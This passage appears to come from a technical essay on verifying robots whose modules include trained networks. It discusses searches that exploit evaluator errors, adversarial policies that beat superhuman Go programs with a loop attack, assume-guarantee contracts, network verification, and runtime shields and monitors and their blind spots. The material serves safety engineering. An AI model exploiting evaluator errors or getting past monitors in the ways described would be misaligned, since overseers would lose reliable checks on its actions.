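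If a planner instead stops at the first approved candidate, a network that is adequate for an easy task can be almost useless for a hard one, where good candidates are rarer. Suppose that, out of 100,000 random candidates, the network wrongly approves 100 and approves every good one. If 1,000 are good, the first approved candidate is wrong about 9% of the time (100 out of 1,100). If only one is good, it is wrong about 99% of the time (100 out of 101).

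Many evaluators give scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose a search picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good candidates, and the scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner's score will be about 3.2 points too high. If the candidates' true quality is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the winner will be about 2.3 points better than the average candidate. Optimising an imperfect score can therefore still improve the result. It becomes dangerous when a few errors are much larger than any real difference between candidates, as when the network gives a blocked route the score of a perfect shortcut.

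If a search draws N candidates at random from the population that engineers used for testing, its chance of returning a wrongly approved one is at most N times the measured error rate. This bound no longer applies if the search creates new candidates by modifying the best ones so far, because these may be unlike anything in the test data. An average error of 0.1% in testing then places no limit on the error in the final choice.

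Repeated attempts have the same effect as a larger search. The critic in Rosa and colleagues' planning system, for example, wrongly accepted 3 of 7 unfaithful translations, and the system allowed three attempts. If that rate held and the critic's errors were independent, it would accept at least one of three unfaithful translations 81% of the time. Seven cases are too few to estimate the rate well, but even a critic that accepted one in ten unfaithful translations would accept at least one of three 27% of the time.

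### What happened with Go programs

Go has exact rules for deciding who has won, but a program can't search every line of play to the end. Programs such as KataGo therefore use a network to evaluate unfinished positions. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained opponents to defeat such programs. The most successful attack, which involves groups of stones that form a loop, beat KataGo even when the program searched with up to ten million visits per move. Even that much search did not correct the network's misjudgement. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to win convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

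KataGo's developers responded by training it on such attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the loop.

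These experiments are a severe test, because the opponent's training rewarded it for finding weaknesses. A route planner searches for short routes, so it exploits only the errors that make a route shorter. On the other hand, Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for defence, since the programs are extremely strong on average and the game is narrow. The scenes a warehouse camera records vary far more than positions in Go.

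### Can engineers keep the search away from the errors?

One option is to search less. With ten random candidates and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of approving a bad one is at most 1%. But if only one candidate in 100 is good, ten candidates include a good one less than 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, engineers would also need about 3,000 independent tests without an error, on cases like those the search will produce.

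Another option is to penalise uncertainty. Engineers can train several camera networks and let the planner use a cell only if all of them classify it as free. Networks trained on the same images tend to share errors, which limits the benefit. Five networks that each had a 0.1% error rate would almost never all be wrong about the same cell if their errors were independent. But if all five were wrong together in a tenth of the cases where one was wrong, the joint error rate would be 0.01%. The chance of a false gap in the row of shelving would then fall from 63% to about 10%, but it would be 63% again for a row of 10,000 cells. And if every network had learned to detect orange vests, they would all miss the visitor in the grey coat. The penalty would also make the planner avoid unfamiliar cells that are actually free.

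Retraining on the errors that the search finds is useful because those are the errors that affect the robot's routes. The results in Go suggest that success on those errors doesn't show that the problem is solved. Engineers also need to run a new search against the retrained network and judge the search's results without relying on that network.

A separate test of the chosen route can help for the same reason. Suppose a laser scanner checks the planner's route and misses an obstacle with probability 0.1%, independently of the camera network. Because the planner chose the route without using the scanner, the chance of a false gap passing both tests is about 0.06%. But if the planner looks for another route after each rejection, the scanner becomes part of the search. After 1,000 rejected gaps, the planner has had 1,000 chances to find one that the scanner misses.

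## Can a guarantee be carried through a whole system with learned modules?

An engineer may be able to prove that the warehouse robot's planner never returns a route through a cell that the camera network has marked as occupied, but nobody has a comparable proof that the network marks every occupied cell. To work out what the two modules guarantee together, engineers write down what each module needs from the other and what it provides.

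### Contracts

A *contract* for a module consists of an *assumption* about what the module receives and a *guarantee* about what it produces. A module meets its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If the assumption is false, the module may do anything. The robot's contracts might be:

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | The lights are on and the lens is clean | The marks include every occupied cell |
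| Route planner | The marks include every occupied cell | No cell on the route is occupied |
| Motor policy | No cell on the route is occupied | The robot enters no occupied cell |

Engineers can compose two contracts if the first module's output is the second module's input and the first guarantee implies the second assumption. The first assumption then implies the second guarantee. In the table, each guarantee is the assumption in the next row, so the robot never enters an occupied cell as long as the lights are on and the lens is clean.

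The planner's part of this argument is exact. The planner avoids every marked cell, so if every occupied cell is marked, its route contains no occupied cells. But a camera network that has learned to detect orange vests doesn't meet its contract. When a visitor in a grey coat is on the floor, the network leaves the visitor's cell unmarked, and the planner's assumption is false. The planner's proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that the route avoids occupied cells.

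The table also leaves out time. The marks describe the floor when the camera took its picture, and a person may step into cell 14 a second later. A more precise planner contract would guarantee only that no cell on the route was occupied when the picture was taken. The motor policy would then need another assumption, such as that nobody can reach a cell between the picture and the robot's arrival.

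One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, a camera network that marks every occupied cell even in the dark meets a refinement of the contract in the table, so engineers can install it without rechecking the planner. If a retrained network needs brighter light than before, its contract is not a refinement, and engineers have to check that the warehouse is bright enough.

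Some contracts are impossible to meet. If the planner must return a route to the dock whatever the camera network reports, no planner can comply when pallets surround the dock. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) describes a check in NASA's requirements tool FRET that determines whether any implementation could always satisfy a set of requirements, however its surroundings behave.

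### Robots verified by several methods

The rover in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) closely resembles the warehouse robot. A detector finds obstacles on a grid, a planner produces routes that avoid them, and a decision-making program picks the shortest. Cardoso and colleagues proved the planner's contract in Event-B, a formal language based on set theory, and verified the decision-making program, which is written in Gwendolen, a language designed for this purpose. They proposed testing alone for the detector because it might contain a learned component, and they considered learned components impossible to verify formally.

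Applying the composition rule twice shows that valid camera input eventually leads to the shortest route, provided that the detector meets its contract, which requires it to report an obstacle wherever one exists. The contract assumes a function, obstacle(x, y), that gives the true state of each cell. A program can look up that state in a simulator, but on a real warehouse floor someone has to check it in person.

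Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, used more methods on a simulated version of NASA's Mars rover, which drives between four locations and avoids high radiation:

- They checked the decision-making program with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach.
- They used Dafny, a language with an automatic prover, to verify how the rover interprets and responds to sensor readings.
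- They modelled the messages to the wheels, arm and mast in a language for communicating processes, and checked them with a second model checker.
- They generated monitors that compared the readings with the Dafny proof's assumptions while the simulation ran.

None of these modules was a trained network. One verified property was that, after a command to drive to location A, the program eventually records that the rover is at A. This property would hold even if the rover stopped elsewhere and the program wrongly recorded that it was at A. The researchers did not link the separate results and left that to future work.

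*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) links such results through contracts in first-order logic. Its example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store.

| Module | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reading the code | Each message can contain only one position |
| Navigation | 47 simulated drives | The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average |
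| Decision-making program | Model checking | The program satisfies hand-translated versions of its guarantees |
| Radiation sensor | Proof by hand | A simple program representing the sensor assigns the right warning colours |

The researchers composed the contracts by hand, using rules like the one above and versions for modules with several inputs or outputs. They omitted the soundness proofs because they considered the rules simple enough to be obviously sound, which is reasonable for a plain chain of modules. The link between each contract and the method used to check it is weaker, and they state that it isn't formal.

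The navigation contract covers every destination, and the researchers had set the navigation software to a tolerance of 25 centimetres. They concluded from the average in their tests that the module met its contract, although the rover stopped 43 centimetres from its goal in the worst run.

To use the model checker, Luckcuck and colleagues also had to rewrite the decision-making program's contract in temporal logic. The contract requires the rover to inspect each waypoint it reaches, but their first translation required only that an "inspect" action eventually follow, at any waypoint. A rover could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the formula by inspecting waypoint 5. They noticed this and added a version that uses the program's own record of inspected waypoints. Another mistake remains in the published contracts, where one assumption is that the radiation is at most 0 in the English version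 but at least 0 in the logical version.

The composition required little of the sensor. The decision-making program's contract assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green, which is true by definition. A sensor that always reported green would satisfy this assumption, and the rover would never retreat from radiation. The sensor's own contract forbids this, but the composition step doesn't use that part. Similarly, if the warehouse planner assumed only that every cell is marked "occupied" or "free", its contract would compose with that of any camera network.

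Contracts make modules easier to replace. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second decision-making program in Dafny and proved that it met the same contract, so they could reuse the composition argument. They also examined 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged their approach applicable to the systems in 20 of them.

An earlier rover was required never to run out of battery, which is closer to the warehouse robot's need to recharge. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews this project, in which a vision module detects obstacles for a planner. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, a model checker proved the battery requirement from the modules' contracts but couldn't verify the planner's requirements on grids larger than 4 × 4. A proof in Event-B covered grids of any size, but for a simplified planner. When Luckcuck and colleagues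 applied their own composition rules to this rover, they could derive only that it recharges fully when required, not that its battery never runs out.

### A translation with a machine-checked proof

In the projects that Farrell and colleagues review, people translated many requirements by hand from FRETish, the restricted English used in FRET, into languages such as Event-B and Dafny. FRET's own translation into temporal logic has much stronger support, because *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) proves it correct in the proof assistant PVS.

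A FRETish requirement for the warehouse robot might be:

In delivery mode, when battery < 20 the robot shall within 60 seconds satisfy charge.

Conrad and colleagues directly define which finite runs satisfy such a requirement. They find the intervals in which the robot is in delivery mode, then the steps within them that trigger the requirement, and then check whether *charge* becomes true in time. FRET's algorithm separately produces a formula about the past, which is true or false at the end of the run. They prove that a run satisfies the requirement exactly when it satisfies the formula. FRETish has eight scopes, such as "in delivery mode", ten kinds of timing, such as "within 60 seconds", and an optional condition, which together give 160 basic forms. The proof covers all of them, whatever expressions an engineer puts into them.

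The theorem has the form of a comorphism's satisfaction condition, with a model map that leaves every run unchanged. The theorem also implies that the formula preserves any mistake in the requirement. Suppose an engineer writes "When occupied the robot shall immediately satisfy !enter", where "!" means "not". In the version that Conrad and colleagues verified, a condition triggers the requirement only when it becomes true, or at the start of an interval if it is already true. If a pallet blocks the cell ahead from step 5 onward, the robot must not enter at step 5 but may enter at step 6. The formula permits this collision because the requirement does. The engineer should have written "The robot shall always satisfy !(enter & occupied)". According to Farrell and colleagues, FRET has since gained a second kind of condition that applies continually.

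The charging requirement has a similar loophole. If delivery mode ends less than 60 seconds after the battery runs low, the robot doesn't have to charge.

### The embedding gap

FRET's translation relates two statements about the same runs. A proof about a neural network also has to relate quantities such as metres to the numbers inside the network. Proof assistants are suited to reasoning about the surrounding program, but the largest network anyone has verified entirely inside one has a few hundred neurons. Specialised network verifiers can handle up to millions of neurons, but they work only with the network's numerical inputs and outputs. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect these two kinds of proof.

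They describe the connection with three functions. The encoding map *e* turns a situation into numbers, the network *f* turns those numbers into others, and the decoding map *u* turns the result into something the program can use. The whole learned component is u ∘ f ∘ e, which means "apply *e*, then *f*, then *u*". A proof about the program then has three steps:

1. If the learned component has property Φ, the program has property Ψ.
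2. If a network *g* has property Ξ, then u ∘ g ∘ e has property Φ.
3. The trained network *f* has property Ξ.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and after each time step a network corrects the car's sideways velocity using the current and previous sensor readings of its position. The program property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and each reading is off by at most 0.25 metres.

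The problem-level property Φ concerns the network's correction. If the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y* are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

|correction + 2x − y| < 1.25

A short calculation shows why this keeps the car on the road. With no correction and a steady wind, the car would move as far sideways in the next time step as in the last. Its next position is therefore

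2 × current position − previous position + correction + change in wind

If the sensor were perfect and the correction were exactly −2x + y, the first three terms would cancel, leaving only the change in wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and under Φ, the correction is off by less than 1.25. The total is therefore less than 3 metres, the distance from the centre to the edge. Daggitt and colleagues proved this step in the proof assistant Agda.

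The encoding map *e* sends a reading of *x* metres to (x + 4)/8, so that readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. The decoding map *u* leaves the output unchanged. If *a* and *b* are the encoded current and previous readings, substituting 8a − 4 for *x* and 8b − 4 for *y* turns Φ into the network property Ξ: whenever *a* and *b* are between 0.09375 and 0.90625,

2.75 < output + 16a − 8b < 5.25

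In the Vehicle language, an engineer writes Φ and the encoding map once, in metres. The compiler then produces three versions:

- a training loss, using one of several differentiable logics
- queries for Marabou, a network verifier, which searches for inputs that violate Ξ
- a statement of Φ for Agda, which can be combined with the proof about the car

The verifier's version fits the pattern of a comorphism. The property Φ maps forward to Ξ, and each network *g* maps back to the function u ∘ g ∘ e. The network satisfies Ξ exactly when the function satisfies Φ. For safety, the second step of the proof needs only the direction from Ξ to Φ: if the network satisfies Ξ, then the function satisfies Φ.

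Daggitt and colleagues have machine-checked proofs that the compiler is sound for the loss and the verifier queries, and that these two versions agree in a general sense. They have not proved the compiler's output for Agda correct. The Agda proof also assumes the verifier's result is correct, because the network is too large to represent in Agda. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

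Training with the loss doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies Φ, so the verifier still has to check it. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and can't handle properties that alternate "for all" with "there exists". Vehicle's proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, while real networks round them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) adds that verifiers usually check a version of the network converted to a standard file format, and that this version may differ from the one that runs.

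### Why the method doesn't extend to images of people

The car's encoding map works because each input has a meaning that engineers can state in metres. The same is true of ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark for network verification, in which a network uses five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, to advise a pilot. Engineers could specify, for example, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

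For the robot's camera network, an encoding map is also easy to write, since it only rescales the brightness of each pixel. Φ is harder to state. It should be "if a person is in the cell, the network marks it as occupied", but to express this in terms of pixels, an engineer would need a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a person in the cell. Anyone who had such a formula could use it instead of the network. This is why Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle isn't easily applicable to computer vision.

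Engineers can instead verify *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an image cause only small changes in the network's output. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in most cases there is no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive. Specifications therefore usually cover a small region around each training image. The network that detects orange vests could pass this test because an image of a visitor in a grey coat would lie outside all the regions.

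The engineer could also define "person" as whatever a second, more accurate network recognises. A proof would then show that the two networks agree, but both might miss the visitor.

### Checks while the robot runs

A *shield* is a program that checks each proposed action against a specification and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Unlike a penalty in training, it can prevent an action outright. A shield could stop the robot from moving into any cell marked as occupied. Marra and colleagues caution that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. If the shield uses the camera network's marks, it will let the robot drive into the visitor.

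The shield must also act early enough. If the robot needs two cells to stop, a shield that checks only the next cell acts too late. Marra and colleagues note that looking further ahead can make the computation much harder.

Monitors only report violations. Luckcuck and colleagues built a tool that generates them automatically from the modules' guarantees, and in 30 runs the monitors slowed the rover's inspection negligibly. Enforcing the guarantees can take longer. They cite RoboSC, a system that increased the average length of a control cycle by about 957%, though this was only 33.5 microseconds.

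A monitor for the warehouse planner could compare each route with the camera network's marks, but it would not raise an alarm if the network failed to mark a visitor. To monitor the network's own guarantee, engineers need another source of information about where people are.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a company's system that relies on such independent checks. Learned modules propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics simulation or algorithm makes the final decision. They argue that a network's confidence in its own output cannot replace these checks, because that confidence has the same blind spots as the output. Their design extends the *Simplex architecture*, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one approaches the limits of safe operation.

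The main measurements concern engineering simulations. In 100 cases with aircraft shapes the system had not seen before, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. The symbolic layer accounted for 13 percentage points on a measure of how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. These results show that explicit rules can make a learned system more useful, but they don't measure how often the rules engine blocked a dangerous action or let one through.

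### Adding up the errors

Since engineers can't prove that the camera network marks every occupied cell, they might guarantee that it does so with a certain probability. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET to such requirements. The extension translates them into probabilistic temporal logic and includes a framework for checking that the formulas have the intended meaning.

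Engineers who compose *probabilistic contracts* can add the probabilities of failure. If the camera network misses an occupied cell with probability 0.001 and the motor policy leaves its route with probability 0.0002, the probability that either happens is at most 0.0012, even if the two failures are related. A proof about the planner reduces the planner's contribution to zero but leaves the other two unchanged.

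Small probabilities add up over a robot's working life. If the network misses 1 occupied cell in 1,000, with each miss independent of the others, and the robot encounters 1,000 occupied cells, the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. The planner's proof does not lower that chance, however exact it is. For the chance to be 1%, the network could miss only about 1 occupied cell in 100,000. Engineers would need about 300,000 independent tests without a miss to be 95% confident of such a low rate.

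The expected number of misses in 1,000 encounters is one in every case, but the chance of at least one miss varies. It is lower than for independent errors if the errors have a common cause, such as a dirty lens. It could be as high as 100% if no two misses ever occur in the same 1,000 encounters.

A contract also has to state what the probability refers to. Missing 1 in 1,000 occupied cells is different from being wrong about 1 in 1,000 of the cells the robot enters. Suppose 1% of all cells are occupied and the network never marks a free cell as occupied. Then about 1 in 99,000 of the cells it marks as free is occupied. A robot that entered 1,000 such cells, chosen at random, would have about a 1% chance of at least one collision. But a planner doesn't choose cells at random, and its routes may favour places where the network makes mistakes.

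A shield with its own laser scanner can lower the risk, even if the scanner is less accurate than the camera network. If the scanner misses 1 occupied cell in 100, independently of the network, the chance that both miss the same cell at least once in 1,000 encounters is about 1%. If the scanner misses 30% of the cells that the network misses, for instance because both detect dark objects poorly, the chance is about 26%.

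Even a correct probability holds only for the conditions under which engineers measured it. Suppose 1 visitor in 1,000 normally goes without an orange vest, and the camera network misses exactly those visitors. The network still meets a contract to detect 99.9% of visitors. But if the warehouse runs out of vests on the day a group of ten arrives, the network will miss all ten.
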